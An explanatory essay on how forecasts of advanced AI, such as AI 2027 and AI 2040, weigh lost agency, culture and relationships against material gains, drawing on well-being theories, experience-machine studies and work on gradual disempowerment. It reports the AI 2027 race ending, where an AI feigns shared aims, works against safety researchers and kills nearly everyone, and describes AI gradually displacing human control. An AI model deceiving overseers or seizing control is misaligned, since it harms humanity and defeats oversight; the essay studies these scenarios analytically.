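# How forecasts of advanced AI should weigh losses of human agency, culture and relationships against material gains

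## What do forecasts of advanced AI say about how people will live?

Forecasters use "advanced AI" to mean computer systems that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have published accounts of what might follow if companies built such systems within a few years. The most detailed accounts describe enormous material gains: economies that grow many times faster than today's, cheap goods, cures for most diseases, and an income for everybody whether they work or not. They also describe people handing over to AI much of what they now decide and do for themselves. A larger income would not obviously make up for some of these losses, such as losing a say in public decisions, a craft, or a place in other people's lives. Weighing such losses against the gains involves both facts and values, and a forecaster working on the facts can easily make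 value judgments without noticing.

Much of this work consists of scenario forecasts, which are dated, step-by-step stories of how the future could go, meant to be plausible. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. The team started from the spring of 2025 and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then scrapped the result and started over many times. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that published the story, also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out events, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

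Suppose a consultant predicts that a town's paper mill will close in 2029. If she adds that she is 70% sure, the town can check over many such forecasts whether the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If she also says the closure would be bad, that is a value judgement, and waiting until 2029 won't settle it. Two residents can agree on every fact about the closed mill, from the lost wages to the cleaner river, and still disagree about whether the town is better off.

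Adding detail to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess and as one of many possible futures. The AI Futures Project considered the year in the title the most likely one for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across nearly all mental work). To prevent misunderstandings, it later added that its median dates had been somewhat later.

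### What people could lose

Forecasters have standard measures for income and employment. They mostly describe the other things at stake, such as agency, culture and relationships, in ordinary words with overlapping meanings, so those words are worth defining.

Individual agency is a person's capacity to form their own aims, judge for themselves and affect their own life by their choices. A nurse exercises it when she decides at forty that she would rather teach, works out what she would have to give up, and retrains. Collective control is the ability of people together to steer, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their society. A town's residents have some collective control if they can vote out the council that closed the library and get it reopened. People can have one without the other. Under a mild and competent dictatorship, the nurse may be free to change careers even though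 the residents have no way to get the library reopened.

A cultural practice is a shared activity with its own standards and history, such as a craft, a language, a ritual or a science. Members of a village choir, for example, know what counts as singing a hymn well because earlier singers worked it out and passed it on, and even a good recording doesn't keep the choir going. A relational good, such as a friendship, exists only between the particular people who take part in it. If an old friend moves away and somebody equally kind and funny moves in next door, you may make a new friend, but you can't transfer the old friendship to the newcomer. These categories overlap, since the choir is also where its members see their friends, and a single event such as the loss of a job can affect all of them.

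### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The two endings split over a decision in the autumn of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on AI systems for most of its AI research, and its safety researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. They keep using it in the "race" ending and hold back in the "slowdown" ending, where the United States ends up with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best people in every field) that a small group of humans controls. In *Our first project*, its announcement of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls the slowdown ending "utopia (sort of)".

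In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues spend a few hundred words on daily life. By late 2028 people are losing their jobs, but AI systems inside the government manage the change so skilfully that people are "happy to be replaced". In 2029 robots are commonplace, cities are clean and safe, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries, but inequality has risen sharply. Everyone has enough, though not everyone can have a penthouse in Manhattan, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the tiny circle of people who control the AIs. Some people do makeshift government jobs and others live on the basic income. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that humanity could easily become "a society of superconsumers". Many people do give in to consumerism and are happy enough with it, while others turn to religion or to hippie-style anti-consumerist ideas.

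The main reassurance about individual agency is that everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which does its best to answer questions about their life plans honestly, "except on certain topics". Collective control looks less secure. Some citizens want to ask the AI what kind of society to build, and others object that it is so persuasive that asking it amounts to letting it decide. A superintelligent surveillance system is used mostly against real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations helps defuse much of the dissent. Around 2030, countries start joining a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control. The scenario barely mentions family and friendship. The nearest it comes is a footnote listing matters that society or its government would have to settle, including whether people may use AI to ensure that their children never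 lose their faith.

In another footnote, the AI Futures Project writes that for most people the long-run outcome would be "overall very positive compared to their 2025 expectations". This and "utopia (sort of)" are evaluations, although the team's stated goal for the scenario is predictive accuracy. The team doesn't list what it counted in reaching the judgment in the footnote, and it refers readers who want the philosophy to *Deep Utopia*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. The team wrote that ending second and says it was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

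For about two years, ordinary life in the race ending is much the same as in the other ending. The sentence about people who are happy to be replaced appears in both, almost word for word, with a different AI's name. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases and poverty is over. Most people either go through the motions of their old jobs or relax on what the AI Futures Project calls an "incredibly luxurious" basic income, and most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose "hyper-entertainment" over protest. Then in mid-2030 the AI, which had only pretended to share human aims, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

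Until that moment hardly anyone could have told from their income, health or leisure which ending they were living in. The difference lay in who was in control, and the authors place the last plausible chance of human control in the 2027 holiday season, which they describe as a time of incredible optimism. (Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many separate replacements of people by AI, have in mind a future in which no such attack ever comes.)

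In both of its endings, AI 2027 gives figures mainly for the economy and its machines. In the race ending, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, the Dow Jones index passes one million, and economic growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold over a few years. The scenario describes what people do all day, and what they think of it, in prose rather than figures.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

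The same organisation released a second long scenario in July 2026. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to stretch the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Although Plan A is a recommendation, the authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the plan comes about and doesn't end in catastrophe.

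Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and did some of the writing for Plan A, describes the plot more fully in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He calls the scenario "a wish list". It is written on the assumption that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would. The United States and China agree to locate and monitor nearly all the world's AI chips, and then raise the permitted level of AI capability in step. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts. They spend the following years using those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims people intend, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

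Even with the pause, the scenario's economic growth has no precedent. Growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and governments then hold it to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their allowances. The modern economy doubles every twenty years or so. According to a footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes in the comments under the AI Futures Project announcement, world output rises roughly 200-fold over the 2030s (after correcting an obvious slip in the wording), and the average person's real wealth rises by about as much. That is between seven and eight doublings in ten years, or average growth of 70% a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

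Instead of wages, everyone gets a yearly payment called a "citizen's dividend". In the Astral Codex Ten account, it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars already adjusted for steep falls in prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, when an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold. Alexander explains that the government pegs the dividend to computing power, production of which soars. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, a news item for investors, gives $1 million for 2035 instead. The difference seems to matter little for how people would live, and neither figure measures what the money would be worth to the person who received it.

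In this scenario, voters, politicians and journalists use AI forecasters well before 2040 to judge what a policy would do, and the authors hope that this will encourage attempts at large political reforms. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader still make the day-to-day decisions, but AI gets the final say over the powers a reckless leader could use to cause a catastrophe, above all nuclear weapons. If somebody attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason, the AI refuses. People could still collectively steer and contest ordinary policy, but it is unclear whether they could reverse the handover.

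Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, asked Kokotajlo what 2036 and 2037 would be like to live through. He was definite that robots would have put up new apartment buildings in the previous few years, goods would be very cheap, and everybody would feel incredibly wealthy compared with a decade earlier. "On the social side, these things are hard to predict," he went on, in the part of the interview that Rodriguez and Cox reproduce. He still expected massive disruption, "some good, some bad". Political factions would break up and re-form around quarrels that nobody has today, and many ideologies would give way to others that respond to ideas the AIs had come up with. He compared this to the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions, which changed people's religion and politics as well as their wealth.

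Rodriguez then asked whether people could keep up. Kokotajlo thought that society would change far more slowly than the speed of the AIs suggests, because humans would still think at their ordinary pace, but that the change would still feel very rapid to the people living through it. He admitted that the social side is hard to predict, which is a point about likelihood. He also admitted that the changes would be partly good and partly bad, which is a value judgement, and better forecasting wouldn't by itself settle which changes are good and which are bad.

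One reviewer, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the narrative as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and expects the real future to be less relatable than the one in the story. If that is right, the passages on daily life would probably be the least accurate, since they depend on people and institutions staying recognisable.

### Five futures and a canvass of experts

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five shorter scenarios instead of one long one and published them as *Advanced AI possible futures*. Its researchers consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which roughly means listing the main uncertainties and the values each could take, then building stories from consistent combinations. In CFG's summary of these futures, AI capabilities may level off, corporations may consolidate their power, states may compete, or AI that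 improves itself may take off quickly. The researchers don't predict which of these will happen. They want to show policymakers how different assumptions about the pace of progress and the concentration of power lead to different problems.

Who holds power varies between the scenarios, so collective control is one of the exercise's main subjects. The scenarios describe ordinary life through what people use AI for. Early in the one where progress levels off, online shops automate the testing of their web pages, and universities try out AI teaching assistants that coach students in real time. The same systems still make confident mistakes, such as saying that bowling balls float.

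Anderson and Rainie (2025), of Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked experts directly about human traits for *Being Human in 2035*. More than 175 people wrote fairly long essays and nearly 200 gave a full response of some sort, according to the center's *Essays Part I*. The respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample, so counts of their answers can't be generalized to experts as a whole.

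Many of the respondents worried that a decade of AI use would harm empathy, social and emotional intelligence, complex thinking, the ability to act independently and people's sense of purpose. Some hoped it would improve curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts therefore had both hopes and worries about individual agency. Taken together, their answers allow for a future in which people make better decisions with AI's help but are less able to act without it. The answers cover relationships only indirectly, through empathy and emotional intelligence. Friendships draw on these capacities, but someone could keep both and still have fewer friends.

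According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, the experts had to consider whether a deepening partnership with AI "will have changed being human for better or worse" and AI's likely impact on "core human traits and behaviors". They were therefore evaluating the change as well as forecasting it. An answer of "worse" doesn't show how much change an expert expects, because they may expect a huge change and mind it a little, or expect a small one and mind it a great deal.

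These writers differ a good deal in where they use numbers, where they use words and what they leave aside.

| Source | In numbers | In words | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, the endings of *AI 2027* | Robot output, share prices, the speed-up in growth | Job loss, basic income, inequality, surveillance, who controls the AIs, consumerism and religion | Friendship and family, apart from passing mentions; the fate of particular crafts or languages |
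| *AI 2040: Plan A*, in the accounts by Astral Codex Ten and Rodriguez and Cox | Growth, share of people in paid work, the dividend, the odds of the plan and of catastrophe | The handover of government, changes in politics, ideology and religion | Friendship and family; the fate of particular crafts or languages |
| CFG, five scenarios | Dates for the stages of the story | The pace of AI progress, concentration of power, everyday uses of AI | A prediction of which future will come about |
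| Anderson and Rainie, expert canvass | Experts' opinions, as distinct from outcomes | Empathy, emotional intelligence, independent action, purpose, curiosity, creativity | Figures for growth, income or employment, which the question doesn't ask for |

A precise forecast can leave open whether the outcome would be good or bad. If 8% of Americans were in paid work, someone who disliked her job and now receives a large dividend could see that as a release. A colleague who got most of his friends, skills and standing in the town from the same work could see it as a disaster. Both would have understood the forecast correctly. Kokotajlo himself thinks the upheaval could turn out well or badly depending on policy. To say which, he would need a view on what the jobs had been giving people besides money, and whether they could get it in some other way.

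## Why would losing agency, culture or relationships be bad?

People who lose their work, their vote or their friends often lose income, safety or happiness as well, and nearly everyone agrees that those matter. It is harder to say whether the losses would still be bad if AI made up for all of these effects, as in a hypothetical town whose residents are rich, healthy and content. An AI system chooses their careers and runs the council, making better decisions than they would. It composes the music they hear, and artificial companions provide nearly all their company. The residents know all this, nobody tricks or mistreats them, and their contentment lasts. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with this town, partly because they disagree about what makes a life good and partly because they have different kinds of badness in mind.

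### Four ways a good can matter

Suppose the town once had a choir, which closed when anyone could call up a better performance at any hour. The choir may have mattered because singing together kept people from being lonely. Philosophers call such goods instrumental. The standard example is wealth, which is valuable only for what it leads to, according to Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). If the companions now keep the former singers from being lonely, none of this instrumental value has been lost.

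Singing with their neighbours may also have been part of what made the singers' lives good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful to them. Such goods have final value, meaning they are valuable for their own sake. If singing together has final value, losing it makes the singers worse off even when nothing else in their lives changes, although some other good might make up for the loss.

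The choir could also have had final value apart from anyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world that contains nothing except a stunning Vermeer painting. Many people would say this world has some value, even though nobody is there to benefit. If a two-hundred-year-old way of singing has value like that, its end is a loss even if every former singer is better off. Welfarists disagree, because they think the value of an outcome depends only on how well the lives in it go.

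The singers may also have had a claim to their choir. If the council sold the rehearsal hall without asking them, it wronged them, and their later happiness doesn't undo the wrong. If they all agreed to disband, nobody wronged them, but they may still have lost something. A welfarist can accept many such claims, since people often have rights to things that are good for them, such as freedom.

A forecaster who predicts that nine in ten choirs will close by 2040 needs to know which kind of loss she means, because each kind calls for different evidence. If choirs matter as a means of reducing loneliness, she should look at loneliness, and if her forecast already includes it, adding the closings would count the same harm twice. If singing is part of the singers' well-being, she needs to know how many people sang and what they do instead. If the tradition has value of its own, losing the last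 choir that practices it matters far more than losing the ninetieth, and paying the singers doesn't make up for the loss. If the singers have a claim to a say in whether their choir closes, she needs to know who made the decision and whether the singers agreed.

Even AI's effects are hard to determine at present. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of how AI affects human well-being and classed 54% as conceptual. Hardly any of the 768 dealt with how people feel about their lives or how AI affects their thinking.

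### What the theories imply about the town

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view the residents are doing very well, as long as their contentment is pleasant and not just an absence of complaints. Bramble defends the view in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* by appealing to an "experience requirement" that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. Losing the vote therefore doesn't in itself harm a resident who never misses it. Hedonists can still worry about the effects of the loss, for example that she will get bored, or that a town which has forgotten how to run itself will become miserable if the AI fails.

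In the simplest version of hedonism, Jeremy Bentham's, only the length and intensity of pleasures and pains count, so enough pleasure outweighs any loss. In one objection, a soul in heaven chooses between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, yet many people say they would refuse it at any length. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would be better. They would also have to accept that a long enough period of mild enjoyment would make up for everything the town's residents gave up.

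John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this by judging pleasures on their quality as well as their length and intensity. He thought some pleasures are better by nature, and that people who have experienced both kinds can tell us which. A resident who used to lead the choir and now only listens could compare leading with listening, but someone born after the choir closed couldn't. The usual objection to Mill is that if one pleasure is better than another because it is nobler, then something other than pleasantness seems to make it better.

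According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. Feeling satisfied isn't enough. A resident who wants another human being to love her but has settled for an AI companion lacks something important, even if she is cheerful. Her neighbour, who only ever wanted good conversation, may lack nothing. On this theory, we can't tell how well the town is doing until we know what its residents want.

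This makes it important where their wants come from. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for more of it every morning, with an unlimited free supply. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, then taking up the drug improves your life, which is hard to believe. The same would go for an AI that gave the residents cravings it could easily satisfy. Desire theorists can reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should take priority, and few people want to be addicts. But a young man raised in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. Children born in the town would be in much the same position with regard to human friends. (Preferences that people form by getting used to having few options are known as adaptive preferences.)

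Some theorists appeal instead to what people would want if they knew all the facts, but this helps less than it seems to. If the monk doesn't actually want to be a gardener, making him one satisfies none of his desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who says it would still be good for him has given up the desire theory.

Desire theories have greatly influenced forecasting through economics. Because pleasure is hard to measure, economists took people's choices to reveal their preferences and used money to measure how far those preferences were satisfied. Income figures are therefore reasonably good at tracking wants that people can satisfy by buying things, but much worse at tracking others, such as wanting to keep an old friend.

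According to objective list theories, some things besides pleasure and getting what one wants are good for people. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some theorists add autonomy, meaning living one's own life reflectively and for oneself. If these are all goods, the residents have lost at least two major ones, whether or not they mind. They have probably gained others, such as pleasure. We would need to weigh the gains against the losses to say whether the residents are worse off overall, and the list doesn't include weights. People do manage to weigh goods like these, for instance when they consider a highly paid job far from their friends and family.

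Critics find it elitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. That considerably weakens the case against the town, because residents who wouldn't want or enjoy human friends are then missing nothing by not having them. Another response is that a view about well-being doesn't justify interfering with anyone, since we can think that the residents lead impoverished lives and also that they have every right to live that way.

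Perfectionists, such as the philosopher Thomas Hurka, think that something is part of a good life because it develops human nature. For Aristotle, reasoning is the characteristic human activity, so a good life consists in reasoning well. A perfectionist would say that the residents are doing badly to the extent that they no longer make serious decisions, even if the AI decides better, because its reasoning doesn't exercise theirs. But how well they do also depends on how they spend their time. A resident who studies geometry with an AI tutor may develop her mind further than her grandmother did working in a shop. Aristotle's argument also has a gap, because someone could be an excellent example of a human being without doing what is best for themselves.

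The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, which judges people's condition by what they are really able to do and be. Sen points out that a starving person and a fasting person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. Likewise, we can't tell how much the residents have lost just from how they spend their days. They have lost little if they could take back a decision or find a human friend whenever they wished, but a great deal if they no longer know how to run a council or have nobody left to sing with, even if they are content. A resident's capabilities can also depend on her neighbours' choices, since she can't have a human friend if everyone else prefers their companions.

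Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include practical reason (roughly, being able to work out what a good life is and plan one's own), affiliation with other people, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each, and that having plenty of one doesn't make up for having too little of another. So in her view, the town's wealth can't compensate for the loss of political control. Sen prefers not to fix a list and leaves it to public discussion to decide which capabilities count and how much, which the residents may find difficult once they have stopped discussing what their council does.

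In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) considers a world much like this town, in which a benevolent AI manages people's lives as a legal guardian would. Krook claims that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy, and supports this with the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writers. But Krook also argues that the slaves weren't truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on how slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. If that is right, a hedonist would condemn slavery too, and we can learn little from the example about people who really are content. The claim that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy needs some other support, such as the idea that it is bad to live under a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

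### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that something besides experience matters. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, you plug in for the rest of your life and forget having done so. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument against hedonism goes roughly like this:

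1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside affects how good it is for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel at least as good as life outside, and probably much better.
3. So if hedonism is true, plugging in would be at least as good for you as staying out.
4. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
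5. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
6. The best explanation for that is that contact with reality really is part of a good life.
7. So hedonism is probably false.

Steps 4 and 5 closely follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), which then criticises both. Step 6 is there because a majority can value something that isn't valuable. Most people value wealth, for example, but those who don't aren't necessarily making a mistake.

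The experiments mostly bear on steps 4 and 5. Cosker-Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that when the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original story to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. About a third of those who refused seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 29% said they would plug in. When they replaced the machine with a pill, 53% said they would take it. But the pill changes how people feel, not what they perceive, so it doesn't test the value of contact with reality.

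De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that they were already living in a machine and to say whether they wanted to unplug. 87% said they would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributes these answers, and most people's refusal of Nozick's offer, to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He concludes that the refusal isn't evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

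De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so the true figure behind the 50% could easily be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. The prison result is weak evidence that people don't value reality, since almost everyone would rather not be in prison. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the share who chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure matches only the prison version.) The Monaco result is more surprising, but *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) presents another explanation, from the philosopher Basil Smith. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know, and it isn't irrational to want to keep them.

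Reversing Nozick's story also leaves status quo bias in place, but makes it favour the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking 82 people to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. In this version, 54.5% recommended the machine, close to 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's story. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes only 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to asking about a stranger and 16 to removing irrelevant details. Status quo bias therefore seems to affect people's answers, but less than the headline figures suggest.

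The same conference slides report a newer study, in which people chose for themselves whether to accept a permanent and more enjoyable life in a machine. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% said they should accept. In a second version, all the person's family and friends had already entered machines of their own and were out of reach, but the person could live with enhanced simulations of them. Of the 101 people who read this version, 68% said they should accept. Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but that doesn't follow, because the percentages don't measure how much each person values reality. A hedonist could also explain the difference by saying that reality is less pleasant without friends and family. Still, attachment to particular people may explain a good deal of what looked like attachment to reality.

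These studies weaken step 4, since the "vast majority" falls to 58% when the story is clearer. That is still a majority, but many reasonable people would plug in. People who chose the machine aren't necessarily hedonists, though. Cosker-Rowland points out that someone could think contact with reality is good for us but pleasure is better for us. Such a person would avoid the prison, might hesitate over Monaco and could well send Boris to the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that the answers reflect how people trade goods off and aren't direct evidence of which things they consider valuable.

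To separate the two, Cosker-Rowland gave 81 people a version of the Boris story in which both lives would be equally happy. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality. They couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a severe flaw. Cosker-Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A harder problem to answer is that when choosing reality means giving up no happiness, even someone who is nearly sure of hedonism has a reason to choose it, in case hedonism is wrong. So the study suggests that most people give reality some weight, but possibly very little.

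Hedonists can accept all of this and still reject step 6. They often point out that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they don't treat them merely as sources of pleasure. If so, believing that such things matter in themselves would be useful even if it were false. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends his explanation and mentions that some users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. The experiments leave hedonism in a better position than textbooks used to suggest, but give little positive reason to believe it.

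The residents of the town know what is real, unlike people in an experience machine, so the importance of contact with reality wouldn't by itself show that they need to make their own decisions or music. Nozick's own explanation is more relevant, because he thought that we want to do certain things and be a certain way, as well as have the experiences that go with them. The residents get good decisions and good songs without doing much deciding or composing, so anyone who refuses the machine for Nozick's reason should have doubts about the town too.

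The table below applies each view to the kinds of loss in the town. The objective list used here includes autonomy, friendship and knowledge, and the capabilities approach is Nussbaum's version. The last two rows are about value apart from welfare and about people's claims, both of which can supplement a theory of well-being.

| View | Individual agency | Collective control | Cultural practices | Friendships |
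|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Only through effects on pleasure and pain | Only through effects on pleasure and pain | Only through effects on pleasure and pain | Only through effects on pleasure and pain |
| Desire satisfaction | Directly if the person wants it; otherwise only through effects on other desires | Directly for those who want a say; otherwise only through effects | Directly for those who want the practice to continue; otherwise only through effects | Directly if the person wants human friends; otherwise only through effects |
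| Objective list | Directly, as autonomy | Only through effects, unless the list includes it | Only through effects, such as lost knowledge | Directly |
| Perfectionism | Directly, as the exercise of reason | Only through effects on people's chances to use their capacities | Only through effects on people's chances to use their capacities | Directly if human nature includes living with others |
| Capabilities approach | Directly, as practical reason | Directly, as political control | Only through effects on what people can do | Directly, as the ability to have friends |
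| Final value apart from welfare | Not counted | Not counted | Directly | Not counted |
| Claims | Directly if someone takes it without consent | Directly if someone takes it without consent | Directly if someone stops people from carrying it on | Not counted if a friend freely leaves |

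## Does it matter who governs if people are well governed?

The AI that runs the imaginary town's council makes better decisions than the residents would, and it has never mistreated anyone. Some residents might say this settles the matter, since a council exists to keep the streets lit and the schools open. Others would want to know whether they could remove the AI, and what would happen to them if it changed. Forecasters face the same disagreement, because several published scenarios end with people who are rich and healthy but have little control over their governments.

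### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control in which nobody seizes power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. These institutions also can't run without people. A company needs workers who turn up, an army needs soldiers who obey, and a government needs taxpayers with income to tax, so each has a reason to treat people tolerably. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

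AI could remove this dependence. American workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, a share that has stayed roughly steady for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People therefore make most things and, through what they buy, decide what gets made. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff and managers will lose business to firms that don't, and wages will no longer be households' main source of income. People will also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so fewer people will be able to do them.

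Governments would also need their citizens less. In the past they extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on oil money or similar income. The rulers of a rentier state can ignore most citizens and spend the money keeping the army and the elite loyal. Replacing soldiers and police officers with machines would also remove the people who can refuse an order.

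Culture has depended on people to spread it, which has limited how much harm an idea can do. A belief or custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems produced and passed on to one another could survive even if it was terrible for humans.

Each of these losses makes the others more likely. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that would make it hire them, and on persuading the public that such rules are old-fashioned. Some remedies also replace one kind of dependence with another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, households no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. The citizen's dividend in Plan A would put people in this position.

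Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even greatly increase their wealth, but direct a shrinking part of what their society does. Suppose households control 70% of spending. If their spending grows tenfold while the whole economy grows a thousandfold, their share falls to 0.7%. The rest could go to vast computing projects whose purposes no human chose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are producing more than ever and have closer ties with one another, but are marginal in the states where their members live.

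In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic goods or freedoms. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or a state that no longer needs its people might stop caring how they live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Their case for absolute disempowerment is weaker, because it requires governments to abandon people after employers have done so. Rentier states show that this can happen, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions before it found oil. Governments also rarely need pensioners' labour but often treat them well, since pensioners vote and have working relatives. So something besides the need for labour leads institutions to treat people well, though nobody knows how well it would work if nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position. Relative disempowerment is the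 harder test of whether control matters, because people who suffer it may still be very well looked after.

Hardly anyone has much influence over who governs, so it may seem odd to worry about losing it. Suppose 10,000 other people vote in a town election, and you know only that the mayor will get between 4,500 and 5,500 of their votes, with every total about equally likely. Your vote decides the result only if the others split exactly evenly, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. With 100 million other voters and the same range in percentage terms, the chance is about 1 in 10 million. By this measure, someone who lost the right to vote in national elections would lose almost nothing.

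But adding up everyone's tiny chance of casting the deciding vote is a poor way to value collective control. If the mayor wins by 1,000 votes, any 501 of her supporters could have defeated her by changing sides. None of them could have done this alone, but she has to take their combined power into account while she is in office. In the town that the AI runs, the residents have lost that power, because all of them could change their minds about the council and nothing would happen.

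### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out how people would react. In his view, they treat technology as the driver of history and omit the social mechanisms through which people make sense of a new technology, organise, and fight over it. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that slow the decline.

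Jedlička's historical examples include English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. He expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI systems while others come to resent them. If fear of losing control led enough people to act early, it could also prevent the loss. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval of this kind brought on by the expectation of superintelligence.

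Jedlička is right that the feedback in the original account runs almost entirely one way, but the account does include social mechanisms. In it, competition puts firms that keep human staff at a disadvantage, and governments become less interested in people who pay no tax.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that relying on AI to handle crises could erode people's ability to govern. Politicians tend to respond to dramatic crises and neglect slow problems. If AI systems handle crises much faster than committees do, human deliberation starts to look like a waste of time. Officials get worse at deliberating each time they skip it, until nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations. Elections still take place, but representatives approve plans they can't evaluate. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls past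 the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

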